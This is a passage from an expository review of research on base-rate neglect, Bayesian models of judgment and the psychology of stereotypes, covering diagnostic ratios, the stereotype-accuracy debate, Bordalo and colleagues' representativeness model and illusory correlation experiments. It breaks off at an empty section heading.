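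*Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation* (Schwarz, Strack and colleagues, 1987) found several such hints in the 1973 instructions. The instructions credited the descriptions to psychologists. Most people would assume that the experts on the panel were also psychologists and had relied on personality. The descriptions also changed from one question to the next while the base rate stayed the same, which suggested that the task was about the descriptions.

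To test the idea, they gave 44 visitors to a university open day the same description of a man, much like Jack's, and told them that he came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Some participants were told that a psychologist had written the description. Others were told that a computer had picked the sentences at random from the psychologists' file on the man, so nobody had judged them worth mentioning. On average, participants put the probability that he was an engineer at 76% in the psychologist version and 40% in the computer version.

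The same change had the opposite effect when the instructions spoke of "researchers" and said that statisticians were good at the task. The average rose from 55% for a description written by a researcher to 74% for one assembled by computer, although this difference could easily be due to chance. Schwarz and colleagues suggested that people who are thinking about statistics trust a random sample more. They had raised this possibility before the experiment, but had said their prediction for these conditions was less clear. A theory that can explain both a fall and a rise needs more support than one experiment with 11 people in each condition.

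Every participant was given the same base rate, so a lower answer might mean only that people trusted the description less. But someone who ignored the base rate and learned nothing from the description should answer 50%. The average answer was 40%, which suggests that the base rate had some influence, though the group was small.

In a second experiment, 48 American students judged Jack. Their average estimate was 73% if they had first judged another man from the same group, 62% if they judged Jack alone, and 51% if they judged him twice with different base rates. People seem to take whatever varies as a hint about what matters. Schwarz and colleagues acknowledged that even 51% reflected too little use of the base rate. The hint is not essential, since students in the football experiment used the base rate just as well when they saw only one.

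### Some use and enough use

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, accepted that all these changes increase the use of base rates but denied that they make neglect disappear. Gigerenzer had written in 1991 that it disappears when people draw the descriptions themselves. Yet in Gigerenzer's own experiment, the answers for all six descriptions departed from Bayes' rule in the direction of resemblance, by up to 15.5 points. Griffin and Dukeshire had found much larger departures with the same design, and people who drew numbered balls from a bingo cage had also given base rates too little weight. Gigerenzer had set aside the result for Tom W. because nothing in the instructions suggested a random draw, but Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that their study of five schoolboys mentioned a random draw and gave the same result.

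They summarized stated base rates as "generally underweighted but not ignored", which is compatible with Koehler's conclusion that people almost always use base rates. In the drawing experiment, changing the base rate moved the average answer by 17.3 points, while Bayes' rule requires 27.4. That shift is substantial use when compared with zero but neglect when compared with Bayes' rule. Even the 5-point shift from 1973 counts as use when compared with zero.

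The choice between these comparisons depends on the question. Zero is the right standard for asking whether people understand that base rates matter at all. Bayes' rule is the right one for asking whether they reach a sound conclusion about a person, and partial use can leave them a long way from it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

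Someone who gives the base rate 60% of its proper weight multiplies the first term on the right by 0.6. The man from the sample of 995 nurses and 5 doctors has a description 20 times as probable for a doctor as for a nurse. This person would put the chance that he is a doctor at about 46%. That is about half the 95% they would give if they ignored the base rate, but still far above the correct figure of 9%.

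For similar reasons, some of Koehler's commentators wanted to keep Bayes' rule as a standard. In *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?*, Thomsen and Borgida (1996) found his critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended both the rule and laboratory experiments. *How are base rates used?* (1996) also called for tightly controlled experiments on how people use base rates and how this differs between groups.

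Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied that counting how often people meet a standard does not explain why they meet it or miss it, and that a psychologist who understood the process could design tasks to make people do well or badly. He complained that heuristics were too vague for this. If people neglect a base rate, a researcher can say they judged by resemblance, and if they rely on it too heavily, the researcher can say they started from it and adjusted too little. Kahneman and Tversky answered that researchers can measure resemblance by asking people to rank it, as they had done with Tom W. That answers the charge that the concept is empty, but a ranking of resemblance does not predict when people will rely on something else.

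### When people give new evidence too little weight

The two opposite errors both appear in one experiment, which Kopp (2025) reported in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*. Kopp collected the data in 1988 for a thesis that Gigerenzer and Hell supervised.

Each of 48 people solved twelve problems with the same mathematical structure. Some were about urns. For example, 15% of the urns are blue and 85% are green, and blue balls make up 80% of the balls in a blue urn and 20% of those in a green urn. Someone draws a blue ball, and the question is whether it came from a blue urn. The other problems were versions of the cab problem, in which the base rate described either the companies' fleets or their drivers' accidents. Half the problems had one ball or witness as evidence and half had three, and the wording referred either to probabilities or to relative frequencies.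 The numbers varied a little between problems, and the answer by Bayes' rule averaged 37.8% for one piece of evidence and 87.8% for three.

| Problem | Wording | Average answer, one piece of evidence | Average answer, three pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | Probabilities | 38.1% | 36.3% |
| Urns | Frequencies | 43.5% | 40.9% |
| Cabs, fleets | Probabilities | 60.1% | 71.7% |
| Cabs, fleets | Frequencies | 77.3% | 84.0% |
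| Cabs, accidents | Probabilities | 65.3% | 70.5% |
| Cabs, accidents | Frequencies | 68.8% | 83.5% |

With a single witness, people gave the base rate too little weight, and most gave the witness's accuracy as their answer. With urns, three blue balls had no more effect than one, although they should have raised the answer by 50 points. Psychologists in the 1960s, who mostly used urns, called this failure to respond to evidence "conservatism". The answers about three witnesses were almost right partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. Ignoring the base rate would have given about 98%, so people must also have given the extra witnesses too little weight.

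The nearly perfect average for one ball is also misleading. With the probability wording, only 29% of people came close to the correct answer, while 35% gave roughly the base rate and 25% gave roughly the share of blue balls in a blue urn. Describing accidents instead of fleets made no clear difference, and the frequency wording did not help. However, Kopp used relative frequencies, whereas Gigerenzer's claims concern whole-number counts of cases.

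Kopp explains the results by competition for attention. In his model, a person multiplies the log prior odds by a weight between 0 and 1 and the log likelihood ratio by 1 minus that weight, so more attention to one means less to the other. Bayes' rule gives both a weight of 1. According to Kopp, problems about urns draw attention to the base rate, while problems about a witness draw it to the evidence.

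Kopp devised the model after seeing the data and did not fit it to them. A rough calculation from his averages shows that, for cab fleets described in probabilities, the weight on the base rate would have to be about 0.28 with one witness and 0.51 with three, which is a problem for the model because the story is the same. He also offers a version in which the two weights can add up to more than 1, and research on urns favours it. He cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Zhu and colleagues of experiments in which people saw balls one at a time. Participants gave their existing beliefs 90 to 95% of the proper weight, but each new ball only 33 to 47%.

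## The view that stereotypes are themselves base rates

In most of the experiments so far, the experimenter supplied the base rate as a number. Outside the laboratory, people rely on their own beliefs about how common things are, including their stereotypes. Researchers can ask people to state these beliefs as percentages and check them against Bayes' rule.

Clark McCauley and C. L. Stitt proposed this view in 1978. The journalist Walter Lippmann, who gave social scientists the term "stereotype" in 1922, had thought of stereotypes as rigid and false, and many psychologists had followed him. McCauley and Stitt's definition left open whether a stereotype is true. Under their definition, people who stereotype Germans as industrious need only believe that industrious people are more common among Germans than elsewhere, not that all Germans are industrious. Traits that Germans share with everyone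 else, such as breathing oxygen, are not part of the stereotype because they do not distinguish Germans from other people.

### The diagnostic ratio

McCauley and Stitt measured how far a trait sets a group apart with the diagnostic ratio:

diagnostic ratio = believed share of the group with the trait ÷ believed share of people in general with the trait

If someone thinks that 60% of Germans and 40% of the world's people are industrious, the ratio is 60 / 40, or 1.5. A ratio of 1 means knowing a person's group doesn't help you predict whether they have the trait, and a ratio below 1 means the trait is rarer in the group than elsewhere.

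A group can have a high ratio for a trait that few of its members have. In the region of champion runners, 0.008% of people are champions, compared with 0.001% of the whole population, so the ratio is 8.

The same ratio also comes from looking at the champions first. The region has 80% of the champions and 10% of the population, and 80 / 10 is again 8. The two calculations always agree if the beliefs are consistent, because Bayes' rule can take this form:

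P(trait | group) / P(trait) = P(group | trait) / P(group)

P(trait | group) is the share of group members who have the trait, and P(group | trait) is the share of people with the trait who belong to the group.

Ratios for large and small groups are hard to compare, because a large group makes up much of the population it is compared with. If 60% of women and 40% of men have a trait, about 50% of all people have it, so the ratio for women is only 1.2. If 60% of a group that makes up 1% of the population had the trait, and 40% of everyone else did, the group's ratio would be almost 1.5.

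### Whether the beliefs fit together

McCauley and Stitt used Bayes' rule to test whether people's beliefs about a group are consistent with one another. They asked four questions about each trait. The answers below are invented.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What percentage of Germans are industrious? | 60% |
| What percentage of the world's people are industrious? | 40% |
| What percentage of industrious people are German? | 4% |
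| What percentage of the world's people are German? | 2% |

The first answer states the stereotype directly. The other three also imply a value for it: 40% × 4 / 2 = 80%. This person's direct answer of 60% is too low, given the other three. An answer of 3% to the third question would have made all four consistent.

McCauley and Stitt found a correlation of .91 between the direct and the calculated percentages. Traits from the stereotype of Germans, such as "industrious" and "nationalistic", had diagnostic ratios above 1. Other traits, such as "ignorant" and "impulsive", had ratios below 1.

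Solanki and Joseph Cesario repeated and extended the study in 2024 with eight groups, two each defined by sex, sexual orientation, ethnicity and profession. Each participant answered the questions about one group. Only half the traits belonged to the group's stereotype. They updated the traits for the second and third experiments using stereotypes that participants in the first had listed.

| Participants | Traits per group | Correlation of direct and calculated answers | Average ratio, stereotypic traits | Average ratio, other traits |
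|---|---|---|---|---|
| 652 students | 10 | .80 | 1.18 | 0.87 |
| 800 students | 6 | .78 | 1.13 | 0.77 |
| 1,200 adults recruited online | 6 | .79 | 1.20 | 0.77 |

These high correlations are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem. Each compares averages over many participants, with one pair for each combination of group and trait, so individuals' inconsistencies can cancel out.

A correlation also doesn't show whether the calculated percentages are as high as the direct answers. For example, someone might think that three traits occur in 20%, 50% and 80% of people in general, and give the same three figures for a particular group. If this person also thinks that the group makes up 30% of the population but 60% of the people with each trait, the calculated percentages are 40%, 100% and 160%. These correlate perfectly with the direct answers, although they are twice as high and the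 last one is impossible. They correlate because a trait's general frequency is used in the calculation and also influences the direct answer. Solanki and Cesario evidently got impossible values, since one of their checks excluded calculated percentages above 200%.

The results are least reliable for small groups. The correlation for lawyers was not statistically significant in the first experiment, and the correlations for lawyers, gay men and lesbians were imprecise in all three. Most participants estimated that lawyers make up between 1% and 20% of the world's population, but even in the United States the figure is about 0.4%. The calculation divides by this estimate, so answering 1% instead of 2% doubles the result.

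The pattern in the diagnostic ratios also had exceptions. In the first experiment, the ratios did not separate the stereotype of lesbians from other traits, though they did once the researchers had updated the list. For Black people, the ratios were the reverse of what was expected in the first two experiments. In the first, every favourable trait had a ratio above 1 and every unfavourable trait a ratio below 1, regardless of whether earlier research had identified the trait as part of the stereotype. Solanki and Cesario suspected that participants were avoiding answers that might seem prejudiced. But participants who scored high on a questionnaire about controlling prejudiced reactions did not show the pattern more strongly, so this explanation lacks direct support. If it is right, the ratio measures what people are willing to report, which may differ from what they believe.

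Mulwa and Triki (2025) pointed out in *Stereotyping as Bayesian Inference among Black Adults in the U.S.* that earlier studies had mostly asked White undergraduates about minority groups. They put similar questions to 870 Black American adults and added material, including stereotypes of White people and police officers. The correlation between the calculated and direct percentages was .34, so the calculated percentages account for only about 12% of the variation in the direct ones. The correlation in Solanki and Cesario's research was .64. (This is lower than the figures in the table, so Mulwa and Triki presumably calculated it differently.) Both the participants and some of the groups were new, so either change could explain the drop.

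Even perfect consistency on this test would not show that people avoid base-rate neglect. The four questions are all about groups, so participants have no description of an individual to weigh against the stereotype. In the engineer-lawyer experiment, people used the base rate correctly until they read a description. Testing how people combine a stereotype with facts about a person requires different experiments.

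### Common traits and distinctive traits

If a stereotype consists of whatever sets a group apart, people should call a trait typical of a group when it is more common there than in other groups. They might instead call it typical simply because many members have it. Most traits fit both ideas. For example, a trait that 60% of one group and 40% of another have is both common in the first group and distinctive of it.

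Joachim Krueger tested how well each of the two ideas predicted people's ratings when the other was statistically held constant. In a 1996 study of national stereotypes, American and Italian participants estimated how many Americans, Italians, English people and Germans had various traits, and rated how typical each trait was. For all four nationalities, the ratings depended strongly on how common people thought the trait was within the group, and the difference from other groups added almost nothing to the prediction.

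Krueger, Hall and colleagues (2008), in *Attribution and Categorization Effects in the Representation of Gender Stereotypes*, tested whether the wording of the question was responsible. They asked 184 American students to estimate what percentage of women and of men had each of 12 traits, such as "tender", "assertive" and "reliable". The students also rated how typical each trait was of one sex. Half of them rated how typical it was of women, for example, and the other half how typical it was of women compared with men. With the plain wording, the trait's frequency within the group had more than twice as much effect on the ratings as the difference between the sexes. With the comparative wording, the two effects were equal. People can evidently take the difference between groups into account, but they do so much less when they aren't asked to.

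These findings count against McCauley and Stitt's idea that distinctiveness makes a trait part of a stereotype, at least if "typical" captures what people have in mind. They do not show that people's percentages are inconsistent, because someone can give four consistent percentages and still judge typicality from the first alone.

The findings also seem at odds with Tversky and Kahneman's question about Hollywood actresses, in which people judged the rarer trait more typical. The choice of traits may explain the difference, since four divorces are rare and striking, while Krueger and colleagues used ordinary adjectives that apply to many people of either sex.

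### Whether stereotypes are accurate

A person's beliefs can be consistent with each other and still be false. Suppose someone thinks that 20% of people and 40% of accountants are left-handed, and that accountants are 1% of all people and 2% of left-handed people. Bayes' rule gives 20% × 2 / 1 = 40%, so the four beliefs are consistent. But only about 10% of people are left-handed, and nothing here suggests that the rate is higher among accountants. Solanki and Cesario therefore took no position on whether their participants' stereotypes were true. To find out, researchers have to compare each belief with facts about the group, the kind of research Funder called for in *Base rates, stereotypes, and judgmental accuracy*.

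The psychologist Lee Jussim argues that most stereotypes are fairly accurate when researchers compare them with data about the groups. *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy* (Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt, 2018) describes the method. Researchers ask people what they believe about a group and compare the answers with a criterion, which is an independent measure of what the group is like. Common criteria are government records such as a census, pooled results of studies of group differences, and self-report questionnaires from representative samples. Researchers usually report a correlation, which shows whether people's estimates rise and fall with the criterion, and a discrepancy, which shows how far the estimates are from it.

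They can do this for each person's beliefs or for the average belief of a sample. For stereotypes about race, ethnicity and sex in the United States and Canada, Jussim and colleagues report average correlations above .40 for individuals and of about .70 or more for sample averages. In a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, Jussim counted more than 50 studies of stereotypes of many kinds. Nearly all the correlations for sample averages and about half of those for individuals exceeded .50, a size that fewer than 5% of all effects in social psychology reach.

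This comparison makes the sample averages look more impressive than they are, because averaging removes errors that differ from person to person. Someone who judges a stranger uses their own belief, so the lower figure for individuals is more relevant to everyday stereotyping.

A high correlation can also coexist with large errors. Here are one person's imaginary beliefs about how many members of five groups finish college:

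| Group | Actual share | Believed share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% |
| B | 65% | 35% |
| C | 70% | 50% |
| D | 75% | 65% |
| E | 80% | 80% |

The correlation is 1, yet this person believes that groups A and E differ by 60 percentage points when they actually differ by 20, and misjudges group A by 40 points. These errors show up only in the discrepancies.

Americans usually know which way liberals and conservatives differ, but they often exaggerate the differences by half a standard deviation or more. For race, ethnicity and sex, Jussim and colleagues found that people underestimate real differences as often as they exaggerate them. However, Krueger and colleagues wrote that most real differences between the sexes are small and that people often exaggerate small differences.

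Whether stereotypes appear accurate can depend on the criterion used to check them. Researchers who compared beliefs about national character with the results of a standard personality questionnaire found almost no accuracy. Another study compared such beliefs with people's behaviour and found high accuracy. The results may differ because people filling in a questionnaire compare themselves with their compatriots. If everyone in a country is punctual, nobody there will feel unusually punctual. A researcher who prefers behaviour as the criterion for this reason should still prefer it when it makes a stereotype look wrong.

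A criterion may itself depend partly on the stereotype. If teachers expect little of a group and teach its members less, the group's exam results will make the expectation look accurate. Jussim (2017), in *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality*, accepts that such self-fulfilling prophecies exist and are occasionally powerful, but argues that they are usually weak and short-lived. A 2018 study he co-authored found that their effects can add up when many people share the same expectation. A commentary on his book noted that a match between a stereotype and the present facts does not show how long the group will keep the trait.

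The studies do not cover a representative sample of stereotypes either. Researchers can test a belief about graduation rates because someone has counted the graduates, but no census records how many members of a group are devious or warm. Jussim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can assess a stereotype without a criterion. They also report that the evidence on ethnic stereotypes is more mixed outside the United States and Canada. One study of ethnic groups in Finland found that people knew little about each group's values. The average accuracy of the stereotypes researchers have tested is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of an untested one.

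Bian and Cimpian object that percentages are the wrong thing to measure. They distinguish statistical beliefs, such as "30% of the group do this", from generic beliefs, such as "they do this". People accept the generic statement that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, although very few mosquitoes do. If stereotypes are generic beliefs, someone can give an accurate percentage and still hold a stereotype that has little to do with it.

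Jussim replied in his SPSP post that Bian and Cimpian had no data on how many stereotypes are generic. He also argued that accepting a generic statement does not commit anyone to a false one, since people who agree that Alaska is cold do not think it freezes there every day. He added that people's estimates about groups are related to the facts, which they would not be if people had no statistical knowledge of groups. This shows that people have such knowledge when asked for it, but not that they use it when they meet a member of the group, which is what Bian and Cimpian question.

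Jussim also criticizes many of his opponents for inferring that stereotypes are inaccurate without checking any against a criterion. These psychologists have often based the inference on mental processes that could make stereotypes inaccurate, such as a tendency to exaggerate the differences between categories. The inference is unsound because people may also correct their beliefs when they meet contrary evidence.

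## The view that stereotypes distort the statistics they rest on

Jussim criticizes psychologists who infer from mental processes that beliefs are inaccurate. His complaint does not apply to a theory that predicts which beliefs a process distorts and in what direction, because researchers can test that prediction. Two such theories concern people's beliefs about group statistics. One holds that people exaggerate real differences between groups, and the other that they come to see a difference between groups that have behaved in exactly the same way.

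### Exaggerating real differences

A common stereotype in the United States is that Floridians are old. About 17% of them are 65 or over, compared with 13% of all Americans, so they are slightly older than the country as a whole, but most are not old. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2015), in *Stereotypes*, explain such beliefs with a model based on the representativeness heuristic. They start from Tversky and Kahneman's remark that a trait represents a group well if it is much more common in that group than in a relevant comparison group.

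The model assumes that people have the true figures stored in memory but recall some of them more easily than others. The authors use the word "type" for any category that a group member can fall into, such as an age bracket or a hair colour. How easily a type comes to mind depends on this ratio:

representativeness = share of the group that is of this type ÷ share of the comparison group that is of this type

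McCauley and Stitt's diagnostic ratio looks similar, but it divides one belief by another and so describes a stereotype that already exists. Bordalo and colleagues divide one actual share by another, and use the result to predict what the stereotype will be. Types with a high ratio get too much weight in the judgment and types with a low ratio get too little. In one version of the model, the weight is the ratio raised to a power, θ:

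believed share = true share × ratio^θ, rescaled so that all the shares add up to 100%

Beliefs are accurate when θ is 0 and become more distorted as θ rises. The table applies the formula to Florida's census figures, using two values of θ chosen only for illustration.

| Age | Florida | United States | Ratio | Believed share if θ = 1 | Believed share if θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 24.0% | 26.9% | 0.89 | 21.0% | 15.0% |
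| 20–44 | 31.7% | 33.6% | 0.94 | 29.3% | 23.5% |
| 45–64 | 27.0% | 26.4% | 1.02 | 27.1% | 25.5% |
| 65 and over | 17.4% | 13.1% | 1.33 | 22.6% | 36.0% |

With the higher value, the judge believes that the state's smallest age group is its largest. In a more extreme version of the model, people recall only the few most representative types. Someone who recalled only the two oldest brackets would think that 39% of Floridians were 65 or over.

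In this model, stereotypes have what psychologists call a kernel of truth, because people get the direction of a difference right but overstate its size. Stereotypes are least reliable for groups that closely resemble each other. If the same type is the most common in both groups, as the 20–44 bracket is here, it cannot be the most representative type of both, so at least one group gets a stereotype that most of its members do not fit. The stereotype of Swedes as blond is more accurate, because most Swedes are blond and blond hair is less common among other Europeans.

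Small differences at the extremes can have the same effect. On the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admission test, men averaged 531 points and women 499, but men were twice as likely to get a perfect score. The model predicts that people will think of top scorers when they think of men, and so overestimate the gap between the averages.

A stereotype should also change when the comparison group does. About 10% of Irish people have red hair. Suppose that 1% of other Europeans do, and that Scots have it as often as the Irish. With θ = 1, someone comparing the Irish with other Europeans would believe that 55% of the Irish have red hair. Someone comparing them with Scots would correctly believe that 10% do, because the ratio for every hair colour would be 1. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that people would instead stereotype the Irish as Catholic when comparing them with Scots.

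The model also produces base-rate neglect. Suppose that 5% of people have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases and gives a false positive for 5% of healthy people. About 49% of people who test positive are ill, compared with about 0.6% of those who test negative. Illness is therefore highly representative of the group that tests positive, and the judge's estimate of the share of that group who are ill rises well above 49%.

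The model differs from ignoring the base rate in what it predicts after a negative result. The test misses 10% of ill people and clears 95% of healthy ones. Someone who looked only at those two figures would put the chance of illness after a negative result at 10 / (10 + 95), or 9.5%, which is higher than the 5% before the test. In the model, a negative result can only make illness seem less likely. Bordalo and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction.

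### Girls and boys in coloured T-shirts

Bordalo and colleagues tested the effect of the comparison group in six experiments, using groups of ordinary objects or cartoon figures. In the last and most refined version, 301 people looked at a picture of 25 girls next to 25 boys for 15 seconds. Thirteen of the girls wore purple T-shirts and twelve wore green. For some participants, the boys wore the same colours in the same numbers. For the others, twelve of the boys wore blue instead of green, so only girls wore green and only boys wore blue. After a few unrelated questions, participants said which colour was most common in each group, and could earn money for accurate answers.

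When both groups wore the same colours, 35% of participants wrongly chose the less common colour, compared with 46% when only one group wore that colour. There was actually one more purple shirt than green or blue, but participants reported an average of 0.54 more in the first version and 0.72 fewer in the second. The girls were identical in both versions, so the difference in the boys must have changed the answers about the girls.

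All six experiments in the series gave results in the predicted direction, but only two were statistically significant. Four resembled the T-shirt task, and when Bordalo and colleagues pooled these (741 people), the share choosing the wrong colour rose by 9.3 percentage points. In the other two, participants judged which group had the higher average on some scale. The predicted effect appeared among participants recruited online but was weak or absent in the laboratory.

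The effect is also small compared with what the model could predict. No boy wore green in the second version, so the ratio for green was infinite, and the formula used above for Florida predicts that people would believe every girl wore green. The results fit a weaker form of the model, in which people rank the types by representativeness and slightly discount the lower-ranked ones.

Other research on comparison groups gives the idea mixed support. Bordalo and colleagues cite experiments in which Asian-American women did better or worse at mathematics depending on whether experimenters had drawn attention to their ethnicity or their sex, but they acknowledge that other researchers doubt how well such findings replicate. In Krueger and colleagues' study of gender stereotypes, average ratings under the two wordings correlated at .97 or higher, and naming the other sex in the question did not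 make women and men seem further apart, possibly because people think of the sexes in relation to each other even when the question names only one.

### Liberals and conservatives

Bordalo and colleagues also looked for exaggeration in two existing surveys of political beliefs. In the first, 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives answered questions about 45 moral issues on a six-point scale. For each issue, some gave their own opinion and others guessed the answer of a typical liberal or a typical conservative. The second was a long-running election survey with more than 20,000 respondents between 1964 and 2012. The researchers used ten questions from it that had been repeated in several years.

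This gave 111 comparisons between what people believed and what the two sides actually thought. In 109 of them, people overestimated the gap between the sides, by 0.62 scale points on average.

People could exaggerate political differences for many reasons, so a more informative test is whether their beliefs about one side depend on the other side's actual position. When conservatives held the same average position on two issues but liberals stood one point further left on one of them, people placed conservatives 0.58 points further right on that issue. The corresponding shift in beliefs about liberals was 0.25 points. Anyone who knew what conservatives thought would have no reason to adjust their answer according to what liberals thought.

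The amount of exaggeration also varied between issues roughly as the model predicts. Conservatives differed from liberals mainly in strongly rejecting the statement that it can never be right to kill a human being. Strong rejection was also the most common conservative answer, and people estimated the conservative average almost perfectly (2.90, against a true 2.99). On whether it matters morally that someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person, few conservatives gave the answers that set them apart from liberals, and people estimated the conservative average at 3.15 when it was actually 4.21.

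Finally, the researchers compared their model, based on representativeness, with a rival in which people remember the most *common* positions and forget the rest. In the moral survey, their model predicted people's beliefs better than the assumption that beliefs were accurate, provided that people forgot only the one or two least representative of the six positions, while the rival never predicted beliefs better than that assumption.

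Both surveys have a weakness that could inflate these results. The election survey asked where the Democratic and Republican *parties* stood, and Bordalo and colleagues compared the answers with the views of people who called themselves liberal or conservative. If parties are more extreme than their supporters, some of what looks like exaggeration is accurate. The moral survey asked about the "typical" member of each side. The question about Hollywood actresses showed that people can call a trait typical while knowing it is rare, so a guess about the typical conservative may not reveal what someone thinks the average conservative believes. A better survey would have asked what percentage of each side held each position.

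### Seeing a difference that is not there

Under the model, people have no difference to exaggerate when two groups are the same. But in 1976 the psychologists David Hamilton and Robert Gifford found that people can still form different impressions of such groups. Their participants read 39 statements, each describing something done by a member of Group A or Group B. The experimenters did not say who the groups were.

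| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good acts | 18 | 9 |
| Bad acts | 8 | 4 |
| Actual share of good acts | 69% | 69% |
| Share of good acts as participants judged it | 66% | 56% |

Participants judged the smaller group to be worse than the larger one, although it had behaved just as well. Psychologists call this an illusory correlation, meaning that people perceive a link between a group and a trait that is absent from the cases they saw. In a second experiment, bad acts were more common than good ones, and participants thought better of the smaller group. So the result does not come from a general suspicion of minorities. Other researchers have found the same pattern with shapes and colours, so it also occurs when people are not judging other people.

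Hamilton and Gifford saw this as a possible origin of prejudice. Most people meet members of a minority less often than members of the majority, and bad behaviour is less common than good. If those two facts are enough to make a minority look bad, a negative stereotype could arise without hostility or any difference in how the groups behave.

The same term also covers an older finding, in which people saw associations they already expected. In a 1967 study by Chapman, clinicians looked at drawings by psychiatric patients, each paired with a diagnosis. They reported that certain features, such as the shape of the head, went with related diagnoses, such as worries about intelligence, although the material contained no such association. Expectations can keep a stereotype going in this way, but they cannot explain how it arose. Hamilton and Gifford's participants had no prior expectations about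 the groups because they had never heard of them.

### Why the smaller group looks worse

Hamilton and Gifford thought this happened because rare events stand out. Group B appeared less often than A, and bad acts were less common than good ones, so a bad act by a member of B was unusual in two ways. Such acts would attract attention, stay in memory and later seem more frequent than they had been. Some experiments supported this. People freely recalled more of B's bad acts than of any other combination, and studies including *Evidence for the Accessibility of Paired Distinctiveness in Distinctiveness-Based Illusory Correlation* (Johnson and Mullen, 1994) found that people were quicker to match those acts to the right group. *Illusory correlation in the perception of group attitudes* found a stronger effect among participants who agreed with the minority's position. The researchers had predicted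 this, reasoning that people notice opinions they share.

Bott (2020), in *New Insights Into Cognitive Processes in Pseudocontingency Inference*, objects that such results may come from guessing. A participant who remembers which group was responsible for 40% of the bad acts and guesses evenly about the rest will correctly attribute about 70% of each group's bad acts. A participant who remembers nothing but has a poor impression of B, and so answers "B" for 70% of all bad acts, will also correctly attribute about 70% of B's bad acts, but only about 30% of A's. Researchers have to look at the mistakes as well as the correct answers to tell memory from guessing.

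Several experiments have done so. Participants saw the old statements mixed with new ones, said which they had read before, and assigned those to a group. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how often people had remembered and how often they had guessed. They found no better memory for B's bad acts than for A's. But participants who had forgotten which group did something guessed "A" more often if the act was good than if it was bad. These results undermine the idea that rare events stand out in memory, but they don't explain why people guess as they do.

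One possibility is that small samples leave more room for doubt. Costello and Watts (2019) argue in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation* that participants are right to judge the two groups differently. Suppose you have met two people from one group and twenty from another, and none of them has a certain trait. It would be rash to conclude that the trait is equally rare in both groups. If a quarter of each group had it, the chance of meeting nobody with it would be 56% for the first group but only 0.3% for the second.

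Laplace's rule of succession gives the best estimate for someone who knows nothing but the sample and who started out thinking every possible share equally likely:

estimated share = (cases with the trait + 1) ÷ (all cases + 2)

The rule pulls estimates towards 50%, more strongly for small samples. Its estimate for good acts is 19/28 (67.9%) in Group A and 10/15 (66.7%) in Group B. So a careful statistician would also rate the smaller group slightly lower.

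This defence of the participants depends on what they expected of the groups beforehand. Someone who thought that people in general behave well about 69% of the time, and expected both groups to do the same, would have no reason to lower the estimate for either group. The rule also applies only to questions about what the groups are like, so it doesn't justify misjudging how many of the statements about B were bad.

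A bigger problem is that the rule produces a gap of 1 percentage point, whereas Hamilton and Gifford found a gap of 10. Costello suggests that people apply the rule to the few cases they remember, which makes both samples smaller. But if people forget 80% of the statements, the rate used in the paper, their average estimates should be about 63% and 60%. No other rate of forgetting raises the gap above 4 points. Costello warns, though, that averaging over many participants also pulls figures towards 50%, which makes the comparison less exact.

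A study with four groups better supports the role of uncertainty. In *Illusory correlation, group size and memory*, Van Rooy and colleagues described groups of decreasing size, from one with 16 good acts and 8 bad ones to one with 2 good acts and no bad ones. Participants estimated that 38% of the smallest group's acts were bad. They could not have been remembering a striking bad act by that group, since they had read about none. Uncertainty explains the estimate more easily, because two good acts are weak evidence that a group never behaves badly (the rule of succession puts the share of bad acts at 25%).

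Another explanation is that people work from the totals. Hamilton and Gifford's participants could easily notice that most of the statements were about group A and that most of the acts were good. They may then have assumed that the common group goes with the common behaviour and the rare group with the rare behaviour. Psychologists call this inference a pseudocontingency. It is nearly the reverse of base-rate neglect, because people use two base rates to infer how group and behaviour are related when they could have learned this from the individual cases.

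The totals alone cannot show which group behaved better. If all 12 bad acts had been A's, only 54% of A's acts would have been good, against 100% of B's. If all 12 had been B's, 100% of A's acts would have been good, against only 8% of B's. But the totals make it more likely that A behaved better. B behaved worse than A if it committed 5 or more of the bad acts, and better only if it committed 3 or fewer. Someone who saw only the totals, and thought every number from 0 to 12 equally likely, would expect 77% of A's acts to be good and 54% of B's. Bott therefore rejects the view that the inference is illogical, and with two colleagues developed a Bayesian model of it. The inference is still a poor substitute for the individual cases when a person has seen them.

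This explanation predicts a different result from the others in an experiment by Bott, Heck and Meiser. Participants read 48 statements about members of the two groups, who lived in two towns.

| | Town X, Group A | Town X, Group B | Town Y, Group A | Town Y, Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good acts | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Bad acts | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Share of good acts | 67% | 100% | 0% | 33% |

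Group B behaved better in both towns. But in Town X most people belonged to A and most acts were good, while in Town Y most people belonged to B and most acts were bad. Pairing the more common group with the more common kind of act, and the rarer group with the rarer kind, therefore favours A in both towns. When participants could not remember who had done something, they guessed "A" more often for good acts than for bad ones in both towns, and their ratings of the groups showed the same bias.

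Nobody in this experiment read about a bad act by a member of B in Town X, so such acts could not have stood out. Small samples can't explain the result either, because Laplace's rule, which allows for sample size, still puts B ahead by 88% to 65% in Town X and by 35% to 13% in Town Y. Uncertainty can justify estimating a smaller difference between groups, but not reversing it. Fiedler and Freytag had also found that people inferred a link when they saw only the totals and no individual cases.

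The totals do not explain everything, however. In the study with four groups, matching rare with rare should have made the smallest group look worst, but participants judged it no worse than the largest. More than one process probably contributes to the effect, and the experimental setting may too. *Determinants of intergroup differentiation in the illusory correlation task* (1999) reports that the instructions can lead participants to expect the groups to differ. People asked to describe Group A and Group B may reasonably assume that the experimenter had a reason for separating them.

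### How large the effect is and whether it lasts

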